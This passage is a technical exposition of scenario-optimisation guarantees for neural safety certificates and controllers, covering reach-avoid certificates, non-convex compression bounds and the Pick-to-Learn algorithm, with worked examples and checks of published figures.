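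Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use the same idea more loosely in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. They fit linear barriers to the features of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images of the state, and count only the linear parameters. For a simulated walking robot, they report lower and upper bounds of 0.09 and 0.18 on the violation probability, from 1,000 trajectories at β = 0.001. But the formula they use can't be right as printed, because with one parameter and no violated scenarios it gives a bound of zero for any sample size. The correct bound in that case is about 0.7% for 1,000 trajectories.

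### A certificate for a noisy system

Kong and colleagues apply last-layer training to their reach-avoid certificate, the one for noisy systems that must reach a goal before an unsafe set. The certificate V is a network with two hidden layers of smooth sigmoid units. Its conditions, with b for the level on the unsafe states, are:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state in X.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
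3. V(x) ≥ b at every unsafe state.
4. G[V](x) ≤ −c at every state outside the goal and unsafe sets, where c is a small positive constant.

The generator G[V] is the expected rate at which V changes as the system moves. In one dimension, with drift f and noise intensity g, it equals f·V′ + ½g²·V″. For example, if the drift is −x and the noise intensity is 0.2x, then V = x² gives −2x² + 0.04x² = −1.96x².

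The system succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/b. To prove this, we stop the system when it first enters the goal or the unsafe set. Until then, the expected value of V falls at a rate of at least c. Since V starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, the expected stopping time is at most 1/c, so the system eventually stops. The expected value of V when it stops is at most 1. If the system stops in the unsafe set with probability p, that expected value is also at least p·b, because V is at least b there and nonnegative elsewhere. Hence p ≤ 1/b.

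Stopping the process is essential because inequality 4 does not apply inside the goal set, where V may rise again. The proof concerns the random process that V induces rather than V itself. Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, warns that even practitioners often confuse the two, and that one function can induce many such processes depending on how they are stopped.

Since differentiation is linear, freezing the hidden layers makes G[V] linear in the last-layer weights as well as V. If V = Σ θⱼφⱼ, then G[V] = Σ θⱼψⱼ with ψⱼ = G[φⱼ], and a computer can evaluate each ψⱼ at any sampled state. All four inequalities are then linear in the weights and b together. The scenario program is

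maximise b, subject to the inequalities that apply at each of the N sampled states.

This is a linear program. Kong and colleagues' theorem gives the usual scenario guarantee, with violation level ε and confidence parameter β, if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m),

where m is the number of weights and biases in the last layer. The controller has to stay fixed. Its output enters the drift, and the generator multiplies the drift by the derivative of V, so optimising both would multiply controller weights by certificate weights and destroy the linearity.

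### The bound-based alternative

The same paper also has a method that proves the inequalities at every state. It fixes b at 20 (for 95% success), divides X into cells and computes interval bounds on V and G[V] over each cell. To bound G[V], Kong and colleagues write the first and second derivatives of V as a larger feedforward network and pass the cells through it. The loss is the sum of the amounts by which the bounds violate the inequalities. For a cell that touches the unsafe set, for example, it includes max(0, 20 − lower bound of V). When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid throughout X.

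If the loss in some region stops falling before it reaches zero, the algorithm adds cells there and restarts training. It also merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin. Kong and colleagues prove that if some choice of parameters satisfies all four inequalities strictly, the loss for those parameters is zero once the cells are small enough, though gradient descent may fail to find them.

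This method doesn't need convexity, so unlike the scenario program, it can train the controller and the certificate together. It was used to do this for four systems with two or three state variables, each with a required success probability of 95%. The hardest was a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from near-hover to forward flight, which required 167,411 cells and 82,071 seconds (almost 23 hours). In simulation, all four controllers reached the goal every time.

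### Comparing the two methods

For a direct comparison, Kong and colleagues used six systems whose controllers were already given. One is an inverted pendulum, and the other five are versions of geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows in proportion to the state and the number of state variables can be chosen freely.

| System | State variables | Bound-based: time | Cells | Scenario: time | ε | Reported success probability |
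|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 422.9 s | 9,227 | 29.7 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.997 |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 13.9 s | 607 | 92.2 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.999991 |
| Brownian motion | 3 | 640.3 s | 7,319 | 92.7 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99991 |
| Brownian motion | 4 | 4,241.4 s | 61,228 | 30.6 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99991 |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 114,282 s | 342,208 | 30.7 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.999 |
| Brownian motion | 10 | not attempted | – | 94.2 s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.999994 |

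*Results from Kong and colleagues. The scenario runs use a million samples and a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁹. The last column is for the scenario method; the bound-based method proves 0.95 in every case it solved.*

Adding a fifth state variable multiplied the bound-based method's time by 27, to almost 32 hours. An earlier method from 2025, which trains on samples and then verifies cell by cell, ran out of memory with three variables. The scenario method's time depends instead on the width of the last hidden layer. It took about 30 seconds for 16 units and just over 90 seconds for 64, whether the system had two state variables or ten.

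The bound-based method ran on an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X with 128 GB of memory and the scenario method on a single thread of an Intel Core i7 with 32 GB, but this difference doesn't explain the gap in times. The gap may depend more on what the times include. With a tenth of the samples, the scenario runs took about a tenth of the time. This suggests that the figures leave out pre-training, since the time it takes wouldn't depend on the number of samples, N.

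This experiment produced the pre-trained certificates that failed on random states in every case study. When their weights were fixed and only b could vary, the scenario program was infeasible each time. Adjusting the last layer alone removed all the sampled violations.

### Which formula gives the reported ε?

The theorem's formula doesn't reproduce the ε in the table. For the narrower network, m is 17 (16 weights and a bias), and the formula gives ε = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a million samples at β = 10⁻⁹, whereas the table lists 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. It is also unclear why m excludes b, which is a decision variable.

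Solving the exact binomial sum from the 2008 theorem for ε gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ for 17 variables, 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for 18 and 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ for 19. So the reported values almost certainly come from the exact sum, with b counted as a variable. The wider network's value fits too, since 64 weights, a bias and b give 1.27 × 10⁻⁴. Better explicit formulas don't match the reported values. For example, *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) replaces the factor 2 with 1.59, which would give 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.

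Leaving b out of the printed formula is harmless if the program is always feasible, because Calafiore's formula for that case uses one less than the number of variables. The program in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* is always feasible, but the reach-avoid program may not be, since the frozen features may be unable to satisfy inequality 4. In that case, Calafiore's correction raises the effective count from 18 to 19 and ε to 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is a negligible change.

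### What the reported success probabilities mean

With five state variables, the table gives 0.999 for the scenario method and 0.95 for the slower alternative, but only the 0.95 is proved. The 0.999 holds only if the four inequalities are also true at the states that the samples didn't cover, as Kong and colleagues say. Combining the figures into "99.9% success with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹" would be a mistake, because ε measures how much of the state space may violate the inequalities, and the success probability concerns trajectories.

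The uncovered part of the state space can be large. Kong and colleagues draw 10% of the samples from the starting states, 10% from the goal, 10% from the unsafe set and 70% from the remaining states. Some such weighting is necessary because, with five state variables, a million uniform samples would contain on average 0.3 starting states. An ε of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ therefore permits violations in 0.008% of the volume of the remaining states. With five axes that each run from −100 to 100, that volume equals a cube with sides of 30, while the starting set is a cube with sides of 10. The bound therefore allows a shell of violations that completely surrounds the starting set, so that every trajectory has to cross it. With ten state variables, the permitted cube has sides of 85.

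A smooth network is unlikely to fail in that exact pattern. A certificate that fails on a small set can sometimes still be useful, but showing this requires a further argument about how the system moves.

A second gap, at the boundary of X, would remain however many samples were drawn. In all six systems the safe set is the interior of X minus certain blocks, so the boundary appears to count as unsafe, and V should be at least b there. Uniform samples land on the boundary with probability zero, so the linear program doesn't enforce inequality 3 there. The system could therefore leave X at a point where V is small without increasing the violation probability. The bound-based method does cover the boundary, because every cell that touches the unsafe set must satisfy the inequality.

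Some of the reported probabilities are also puzzling. For Brownian motion with two variables, the probability rises from 0.99991 with 100,000 samples to 0.999991 with a million, which means that b rose about tenfold. It also rose tenfold with ten variables. With the same frozen layers, adding constraints can only lower the best b. Drawing a new sample could raise b by luck, but this is unlikely to explain two tenfold increases. Perhaps the hidden layers differed between the runs, or the table contains a misprint.

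### What freezing costs

A last layer can only combine the features it receives. In the braking example, both frozen units output zero at 8 m whenever the speed is below 15 m/s, so the controller commands the same acceleration, w₀, at 6 m/s and 14 m/s. If the desired accelerations at those speeds are −1 and −5, no choice of weights can match both.

*Training Under Challenge* (2026) measures this exactly for squared error by splitting the total error into a part that no last layer could remove and a part that a better last layer would remove. If w₀ is −2, the squared errors at the two speeds are 1 and 9, or 10 in total. The best value, w₀ = −3, still leaves 4 + 4 = 8. So 8 of the 10 is due to the frozen features and 2 to the last layer.

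When the last layer must satisfy a specification, poor features lead to a worse objective or make the scenario program infeasible. If it is infeasible, no last layer can satisfy the full specification with those features, so the designer has to change the hidden layers.

Fixed random features can be very inefficient. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) studies matching a single ReLU unit on normally distributed inputs. Gradient descent learns this easily if it can adjust the unit's weights. With a linear combination of fixed random features, either the number of features or the size of the weights must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) adds that broad classes of random features can still approximate any continuous function if there are enough of them.

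This lower bound doesn't directly apply to Kong and colleagues' features, because they come from training. The features were good enough in all six systems, which is encouraging but narrow evidence, since five of the systems belong to one family with linear drift and all six came with a working controller.

A wider last hidden layer gives the network more features to combine, but each feature adds a variable to the scenario program. Increasing the width from 16 to 64 units more than doubled ε in the experiments. With 1,000 units, a million samples at the same confidence would give an ε of about 0.12%, roughly twenty times the value for 16 units.

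## What guarantee remains when the training problem is not convex?

Training the hidden layers together with the last one avoids the drawbacks of freezing them, but it makes the scenario program non-convex. The 2008 theorem then no longer applies, because its proof uses convexity to limit the number of support constraints. Scenario theory can still give a guarantee, but usually only after training, when the designer can count the scenarios that determined the solution.

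### Why every constraint can matter

To illustrate the problem, Campi and colleagues draw a non-convex program with six constraints. Removing any one of them makes a better point feasible, so all six are support constraints.

A convex program with one variable has at most one support constraint, but a non-convex one can have any number. Suppose the designer wants the smallest θ ≥ 0, and each scenario forbids an interval. If six scenarios forbid 0 ≤ θ < 1, 1 ≤ θ < 2 and so on up to 5 ≤ θ < 6, the solution is θ = 6. Removing the scenario that forbids 2 ≤ θ < 3 lowers the solution to 2, and removing any of the others also lowers it, so all six are support constraints. Each further interval in the sequence adds another.

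Support constraints are also harder to find. In a convex program they normally pass through the solution, so the designer only has to check the constraints that hold with equality there. In this example, only the interval from 5 to 6 touches the solution. The other five matter because they block better solutions elsewhere. For a network, a blocked solution could have completely different hidden layers.

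### Counting the scenarios after solving

In 2018 Campi and colleagues proved a theorem that needs no convexity. The designer proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N scenarios and run a fixed procedure that returns a θ_N satisfying all of them.
2. Find k of the scenarios from which the same procedure returns exactly the same θ_N.
3. Claim that V(θ_N) ≤ ε(k), where

ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k)) for k < N, and ε(N) = 1.

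This claim is wrong with probability at most β. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives ε = 5.4% if six scenarios are enough to reproduce the solution (C(1000, 6) is about 1.37 × 10¹⁵), and 7.7% if it takes 11.

The proof applies the crude argument for convex programs to each k separately. The probability of a wrong claim based on k scenarios is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε(k))^(N−k), which the formula sets equal to β/N. These bounds sum to β over k = 0, …, N − 1. Dividing β differently among the values of k hardly helps. Even assigning all of β to k = 10 lowers the bound for that k only from 7.26% to 6.61%.

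The procedure can return a local minimum instead of the global optimum, as long as the solution satisfies every scenario and the same scenarios always lead to the same result. For a network, this second condition means fixing the random seed. But the designer can't calculate a sufficient N in advance, because k is known only after solving.

Campi and colleagues suggest finding the subset with a greedy search that leaves out one scenario at a time and solves the problem again. If the solution stays the same, the search discards that scenario permanently. Otherwise, it puts the scenario back. This takes N further solves, so with 1,000 scenarios and an hour of training per solve, the search takes about six weeks. It may miss the smallest subset, but any subset that reproduces the solution gives a valid bound.

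The greedy search can leave very few scenarios. In one example from Campi and colleagues, a controller has eight steps to bring a system with two state variables close to the origin. Its inputs must be integers from −5 to 5, which makes the problem non-convex, and the matrix that describes the system is uncertain. They minimised the largest final deviation over 1,000 random matrices. Earlier theory only limited the number of support constraints to 511, which is too many for a useful guarantee. The greedy search left three scenarios, so ε was 3.9%. When they repeated the experiment 100 times with new matrices, the search always left between three and seven scenarios, and the claimed bound was correct every time.

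The theorem also covers problems that don't look like optimisation. Suppose a biologist catches 1,000 insects and finds 11 species. One insect of each species is enough to reproduce the species list, so k = 11, and the next insect belongs to a new species with probability at most 7.7%. If all 1,000 insects belonged to different species, k would be 1,000 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. It also guarantees nothing for a network that memorises its scenarios.

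*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting takes almost no work if the uncertain quantity only shifts a limit. Suppose a braking controller must keep its output below certain limits at six fixed inputs, and the limits depend on random road conditions. At each input, only the lowest sampled limit matters. Finding these six lowest limits is a convex problem with six variables, so the 2008 theorem applies. With 1,000 sampled road conditions and β = 10⁻⁶, the probability that a new road condition lowers at least one of the six is at most 2.5%. A network that stays below all six can violate a new limit only when this happens, however the designer trained it. Most network specifications don't have this form, because the uncertain input passes through the network.

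### A sharper bound

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, obtain a better bound by studying the selected subset directly. A compression function selects some scenarios from any given collection. It has the preference property if removing scenarios it didn't select never changes its selection.

Exact optimisation has this property even without convexity. Suppose the rule selects the smallest subset of scenarios that reproduces the optimum, with ties broken by a fixed order. Removing unselected scenarios leaves the optimum unchanged, because the selected ones still rule out anything better. It also adds no new candidate subsets, so the rule makes the same selection. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti, 2024) extends the main results on post-solution bounds to non-convex problems.

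Let φ be the probability that adding one new scenario to the selected ones changes the selection. For exact optimisation V(θ_N) ≤ φ, since a violated scenario always changes the optimum. It is therefore enough to bound φ. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, do this with a short counting proof. Let p(k, m) be the probability that the rule selects exactly the first k of m scenarios and that φ is above ε(k). If no two scenarios coincide, two facts hold:

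- Every group of k scenarios is equally likely to be the selected one. The sum of C(m, k) · p(k, m) over k is therefore the total probability that φ exceeds the bound with m scenarios, which is at most 1.
- If the rule selects the first k of m + 1 scenarios, then by preference it also selects them from the first m, and adding only the last scenario to those k doesn't change the selection. When φ > ε(k), that has probability below 1 − ε(k). Hence p(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε(k)) · p(k, m).

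Using the second fact repeatedly gives p(k, m) ≥ p(k, N)/(1 − ε(k))^(N−m). Inserting this into the first fact and adding up over m = 0, …, N − 1 gives

Σₖ p(k, N) · Σₘ C(m, k)/(1 − ε(k))^(N−m) ≤ N, with m running from k to N − 1.

We define ε(k) as the number that makes the inner sum equal to N · C(N, k)/β. The inequality then becomes Σₖ C(N, k) · p(k, N) ≤ β, and the left-hand side is the probability of a wrong claim.

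The equation for ε(k) has a simpler equivalent form. For N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε,

Nε · P(exactly k heads) = β · P(more than k heads).

A computer solves this instantly by bisection.

| Scenarios that reproduce the solution (k) | 2018 bound | 2023 bound | Convex theorem with k variables | k/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
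| 11 | 7.7% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 32% | 16% | 15% | 10% |

*Calculated from the formulas for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶.*

The 2023 bound is only slightly above the convex one, even though the designer doesn't have to know k in advance. For the integer controller, it lowers ε from 3.9% to 2.5% if the solver found the true optimum. The 2018 bound is still useful because a heuristic solver may lack the preference property.

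As N grows, the bound approaches k/N. Campi and Garatti also prove a lower bound on φ under two further conditions. Each individual scenario must have probability zero, and if several new scenarios would each leave the selection unchanged when added alone, adding them all together must also leave it unchanged. Under these conditions, if the rule selects 100,000 of a million scenarios, φ lies between 9.1% and 10.7% at β = 10⁻⁶.

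The lower bound can fail if scenarios repeat. Suppose every draw produces the same scenario and the rule keeps up to 100 copies of it. After 100 draws the selection no longer changes, so φ is zero even though k is 100. A lower bound on V(θ_N) is even harder to obtain, because it requires that a satisfied scenario never change the selection. Wooding and colleagues therefore give a lower bound only for problems in which a single irreducible subset reproduces the solution, and users of their toolbox must check part of this condition themselves.

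Paccagnan and Tirlea also prove that the preference property alone cannot give a better upper bound. Their example draws N numbers uniformly from [0, 1] and sorts them. The rule keeps the smallest number if it is at most ε(0) + η, then the next if it is at most ε(1) + η, and so on until a number fails, where η is a tiny positive constant. If the rule stops after keeping k < N numbers, a new number changes the selection exactly when it is at most ε(k) + η, so φ = ε(k) + η, which is just above the bound. The bound therefore fails whenever the rule stops early, and the probability that it stops early approaches β as η shrinks. With N = 1 and β = 0.05, for instance, ε(0) is 0.95, and the bound fails when the single number exceeds 0.95 + η, which happens with probability 0.05 − η. A better bound is still possible for problems with more structure, as the convex theorem shows.

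### Why ordinary gradient training gains little

These bounds are useful when most scenarios do not affect the solution, but in ordinary gradient training nearly all of them do. Each step moves θ by an average of the gradients at the sampled inputs, so leaving out one input changes that average and every later step. Even a change in the sixth decimal place matters, because the theorem requires exactly the same θ. The subset needed to reproduce θ is therefore close to the whole sample. If it contains k = 900 of 1,000 scenarios, even the 2023 bound is 95%.

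It helps to use a training loss that doesn't depend on the scenarios and to penalise only violations, because a scenario that θ satisfies at every training step then contributes no gradient. But a network with random initial parameters usually violates many scenarios, and each of them influences the parameters even if the network soon satisfies it.

A large k doesn't mean the network is unsafe. Under gradient training, a new scenario can change the parameters even if the network already satisfies it, so φ can be close to 1 while V(θ_N) is tiny. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) gives a similar example. Each scenario forbids one whole number, and the algorithm returns one plus the sum of the forbidden numbers. The result is larger than each of them, so it satisfies every scenario. If the scenarios forbid 1, 2, 4 and 8, the algorithm returns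 16, and no smaller subset gives the same answer.

This algorithm still has a good guarantee. Its violation probability exceeds ε only if it returns a number that scenarios forbid with probability above ε but the sample doesn't contain. Fewer than 1/ε numbers are forbidden that often, and each is missing from the sample with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The probability of a bad result is therefore at most (1 − ε)^N/ε, which is about 2 in 10 million for ε = 0.01 and N = 2,000.

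*Bound to Disagree* (2026) points out that to use a compression bound, a designer must first prove that the training algorithm produces models that depend on only part of the data. Its main example for deep networks is Pick-to-Learn, which changes the training procedure to ensure this.

### Bounds that hold for every parameter vector at once

The argument about forbidden numbers works for any algorithm that satisfies its scenarios. A uniform bound for networks also doesn't depend on the training algorithm, because it covers all permitted θ simultaneously. It therefore applies to whichever of these θ gradient descent returns, including a poor local minimum.

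The classical uniform bounds use the VC dimension. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014) state in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* that these bounds are usually conservative and require many samples. The VC formula for barrier functions in the previous section requires about 4.1 billion samples for a VC dimension of one million, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. Even when the constraints are linear in the parameters, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters.

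Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, avoids this growth by also considering how comfortably θ satisfies each constraint. The designer aims for h(θ, xᵢ) ≤ −γ, where γ > 0 is the margin. A sample that meets this target has a loss of 0. The loss rises linearly to 1 as h rises from −γ to 0, and stays at 1 above that. With probability at least 1 − β, every permitted θ satisfies

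V(θ) ≤ average loss + (2/γ) · R_N + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions h(θ, ·) can match random plus and minus signs at N samples. If h is the dot product of a parameter vector of length at most Λ and an input vector of length at most τ, then R_N ≤ τΛ/√N, which doesn't depend explicitly on the number of parameters.

This bound is poor for small problems. The linear braking controller 0.2d − 0.3v − 2 has a margin of 0.5 throughout the rectangle. Its parameter vector has length 2.03, and the input vector (d, v, 1) has length at most 31.6. If the designer permits all parameter vectors of length up to 2.03, guaranteeing ε = 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶ takes about 675 million samples, while Calafiore's formula requires 3,364. Rescaling the inputs would reduce the number, but the last term of the bound alone requires 69,078 samples.

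The comparison can reverse when there are many parameters. If τΛ/γ is 10, about 5.1 million samples are enough for the same guarantee, even with a million parameters. Calafiore's formula requires 200 million samples for that many parameters, and it also requires convexity.

Lauer's results also cover such dot products when they are passed through a function of limited slope, such as ReLU, and then combined by sums, differences, maxima or minima. This includes ReLU networks with one hidden layer if the designer fixes the signs of the output weights, because the size of each output weight can be absorbed into the weights inside its ReLU. The bound on R_N then has one term per hidden unit and grows with the size of the weights, so τΛ/γ may be far larger than 10 for a real network. The designer must also fix the limit on the weights before seeing the samples.

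### Which algorithms have a guarantee at all?

A finite VC dimension is enough for a guarantee, and so is a compression scheme of limited size. Berger and Jungers ask whether an algorithm must have one of these properties. By a guarantee they mean that, for every ε and β, some N works for all distributions. They prove that neither property is necessary:

- One of their convex programs has two variables and an infinite VC dimension, yet convex scenario theory covers it.
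- The algorithm that adds up the forbidden numbers has VC dimension 1 but no compression scheme of limited size, even if a different procedure may reconstruct the answer from the subset.
- An algorithm that returns the smallest number not forbidden also has VC dimension 1, but no limited number of scenarios is always enough for it to return the same answer. It is an exact optimisation, much like the interval example, so preference doesn't rule this out.

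Whether a compression scheme with a different reconstruction procedure must exist for every algorithm of this last kind is an open question. (The algorithm must have a guarantee, and adding a scenario that its solution already satisfies must not change the solution.)

In binary classification, by contrast, a finite VC dimension does imply that a compression scheme exists. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that O(D² log² D) examples and a few extra bits are enough for VC dimension D, where the previous general bound was exponential. An AI system found the result. The scheme doesn't give a guarantee for ordinary network training, because it reconstructs a weighted vote of many classifiers instead of the one the designer trained. D² log² D is also very large, in the hundreds of trillions when D is a million.

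Berger and Jungers also propose a finite dVC dimension as a necessary condition for an algorithm to have a guarantee. This dimension is the size of the largest finite set of constraints such that, whichever of them the algorithm sees, its solution satisfies exactly those and violates all the others in the set. It is infinite if there is no largest set. In that case, for any N there is such a set with at least 2N constraints. If P is uniform over this set, N samples cover at most half of it, so the solution violates a new constraint with probability at least 1/2, however large N is.

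However, a finite dVC dimension is not sufficient. Suppose each scenario is a point in [0, 1] that the solution must cover. If 0 is among the sampled points, the algorithm covers only those points, and otherwise it covers everything except 0. Its dVC dimension is at most 2. Under P, let a scenario be 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise uniformly random in [0, 1]. When N is large, the sample almost certainly contains 0, and the solution then fails to cover a new scenario with probability 1/2.

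Berger and Jungers apply these ideas to planning a path between two points around a fixed obstacle and a barrier at a random angle. The shortest path that avoids the fixed obstacle and all sampled barriers has an infinite dVC dimension, so no sample size gives a guarantee for every distribution. If the path must be a parabola, a single sampled barrier that touches the shortest parabola determines it, and a guarantee exists.

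## How can a whole network be trained with a scenario guarantee?

Under ordinary gradient training, nearly every scenario influences the final parameters, so a bound based on counting the influential ones is useless. *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm* (Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti, 2023) introduces a method that keeps the count low by training only on scenarios that the network has violated. The method works with any architecture and can train the hidden layers as well as the last one.

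### The procedure

The designer supplies N independent scenarios, a starting network θ₀ and a training routine. The routine can be anything, including gradient descent with a fixed random seed, as long as the same list of scenarios always produces the same network. Pick-to-Learn then works as follows:

1. Start with θ₀ and an empty list.
2. Evaluate h(θ, xᵢ) at every scenario that isn't on the list. If all the values are at or below zero, stop.
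3. Otherwise, add the scenario with the largest value to the end of the list.
4. Train on the list alone and go back to step 2 with the new network.

If the list contains k scenarios at the end, the designer can claim with confidence 1 − β that V(θ) ≤ ε(k), where ε(k) is the 2023 compression bound from the previous section and doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

If four scenarios forbid 1, 3, 5 and 8, the algorithm that returns one plus the sum of the forbidden numbers normally returns 18, and no smaller subset gives that answer. Pick-to-Learn can instead start from 1, the algorithm's answer for an empty list. One scenario forbids 1, so Pick-to-Learn adds that scenario to the list and the algorithm returns 2. No scenario forbids 2, so the procedure stops with k = 1.

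The starting network must not depend on the N scenarios. The designer can train it on other data, which often shortens the list because a good starting network violates fewer scenarios. Training in step 4 can also continue from the previous network, since that network depends only on θ₀ and the earlier entries in the list.

A list of k scenarios takes k rounds of training. If each round takes an hour, a list of 11 takes 11 hours, whereas the greedy search that leaves out one scenario at a time would take six weeks. The designer can save more time by adding several scenarios per round. The bound still holds, though the list may end up longer.

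### Why the length of the list is enough

Suppose we delete some scenarios that were never added to the list and run the procedure again. The worst scenario in the first round is still there, so it is added to the list again and training produces the same network. The same is true in every later round. The run therefore reaches the original final network, which satisfies all the unused scenarios, and stops there with the same list.

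Pick-to-Learn therefore has the preference property, and the compression theorem bounds φ, the probability that one new scenario changes the list. The same bound holds for V(θ), because any new scenario that the final network violates changes the list, so V(θ) ≤ φ. When the procedure is run on the list plus such a scenario, the scenario may be the worst one in an early round and join the list then. Otherwise, the run reaches the final network and adds the scenario because the network violates it.

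The converse is false, because a new scenario can join the list early even if the original final network satisfies it. According to Paccagnan and colleagues, the bound on V(θ) is loose only because of this difference between φ and V(θ), since the bounds on φ itself are very tight. *Learning by Compression* (2026) gives the bound as k/N plus a margin of order √(ln N/N). More data reduce the margin, but the bound approaches zero only if the list grows more slowly than the sample.

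### How it differs from the cutting-set method

Like Pick-to-Learn, the cutting-set method adds the most violated constraint in each round, but it searches all of X to find that constraint. Pick-to-Learn searches only the N scenarios drawn in advance, so it needs at most N evaluations of h to find the worst one.

Given the controller with the spike, an exact verifier would return a point on the spike. If Pick-to-Learn started with that controller as θ₀ and 10,000 uniformly drawn scenarios, usually none of the scenarios would fall on the spike, and the algorithm would stop immediately with an empty list. At β = 10⁻⁶, the resulting guarantee would be a violation probability below 0.17%, which is true even though the spike remains.

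Pick-to-Learn also chooses each new constraint in response to the current solution, but its bound remains valid because all the scenarios in the pool are independent and the proof accounts for this selection. The procedure can't keep finding new violations forever, because it runs out of scenarios after at most N rounds. A run that long gives no guarantee, though, because ε(N) = 1.

Pick-to-Learn doesn't require the trained network to satisfy the scenarios on the list. Step 2 checks only the unused scenarios, and the bound accounts for the listed ones through the list's length. If no network can satisfy some of the scenarios, the procedure puts them on the list and still returns a valid bound. A designer who needs the network to satisfy every sampled scenario has to check the list separately.

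### Stopping early

The list can grow long if training continues until the network satisfies every unused scenario. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows the designer to stop earlier, for example after a fixed number of rounds. The designer then counts the unused scenarios that the network still violates, u, and the bound becomes ε(k + u).

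Suppose a run with 1,000 scenarios stops with 20 on the list and five remaining violations. At β = 10⁻⁶ the bound is ε(25) = 6.3%. If removing the last five violations would take another 20 rounds, the bound would rise to ε(40) = 8.4%. Stopping early gives the better guarantee but leaves five known scenarios in which the network fails.

Designers can also run all N rounds, save the network after each one and choose the one with the lowest k + u. Because they choose after seeing the results, the probability of a wrong claim can be up to N times as large. With 1,000 scenarios, setting β = 10⁻⁹ for each network keeps the total probability of a wrong claim to at most 10⁻⁶ and has little effect on the bound.

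### How tight are the bounds in practice?

The 2023 experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST. The network had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, so a scenario was a labelled image and a violation was a wrong answer. The network had three hidden layers of 600 units, or about 1.2 million parameters, and each experiment used only 1,000 images for both training and certification. Paccagnan and colleagues repeated the experiment on 60 separate sets of images. In a smaller test, a network with six hidden units had to predict a noisy curve to within 0.1.

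They compared Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes and with held-out testing, which reserves part of the data for checking the finished network. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks or controllers drawn at random from a learned distribution, and they weaken as that distribution moves away from one chosen in advance.

| Problem | Sample size | Method | Bound | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,000 | Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% |
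| Digits | 1,000 | held-out testing | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| Digits | 1,000 | PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| Noisy curve | 200 | Pick-to-Learn | 17.2% | 6.4% |
| Noisy curve | 200 | held-out testing | 25.0% | 17.3% |
| Linear controller | 128 | Pick-to-Learn | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| Linear controller | 128 | PAC-Bayes | 35.3% | 17.9% |

*Averages from the 2023 paper (digits and curve, β = 0.035) and the 2025 paper (controller, β = 0.01).*

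On the digits, Pick-to-Learn produced the most accurate network, but held-out testing gave the better bound and took five seconds instead of two minutes. The best Pick-to-Learn runs used half the images to train the starting network, which left 500 for the bound. With 500 images, a bound of 14.3% corresponds to a list of just under 50 images.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, independently tested the method on larger samples. They trained convolutional networks to tell two digits apart, with roughly 10,000 training images per pair. The error bounds ranged from 0.86% for 1 and 7 to 2.53% for 4 and 9 at β = 0.01, and the lists contained only 0.7–2.2% of the images. Training on so few images reduced accuracy somewhat, with measured errors of 0.25–0.77%, compared with 0.16–0.44% for networks trained on all the images.

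The same paper fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to decide whether product reviews were positive. With early stopping and a more general compression bound, the error was guaranteed to be at most 13.9% and was measured at 5.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an error of 4.2%. The guarantee is not very strong, but a bound that depended on the number of parameters would be too loose to guarantee anything for a model this large.

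Compression doesn't always give the tightest bound. For the average cross-entropy loss on MNIST, Bazinet and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.83 with Pick-to-Learn and 0.011 with PAC-Bayes. They attribute the gap to the selection rule, which always takes the examples with the highest loss without weighing the reduction in error against the longer list of selected examples. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to networks that learn one task after another, with bounds that hold for all the tasks at once.

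### Controllers

For control problems, a scenario is typically a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The linear controller in the table has two parameters and should keep the total cost of a nine-step task at or below 4. Its training minimises the average cost, so some violations are unavoidable, and every sampled scenario that violates this limit must end up on the list.

By the formula for ε(k), the bound of 29.4% corresponds to a list of about 21 of the 127 scenarios that remained after one was used to build the starting policy. This list is 16% of those scenarios, almost the same as the measured risk. Nearly all of the bound's looseness therefore comes from the statistical margin for such a small sample, and little from the difference between φ and V(θ).

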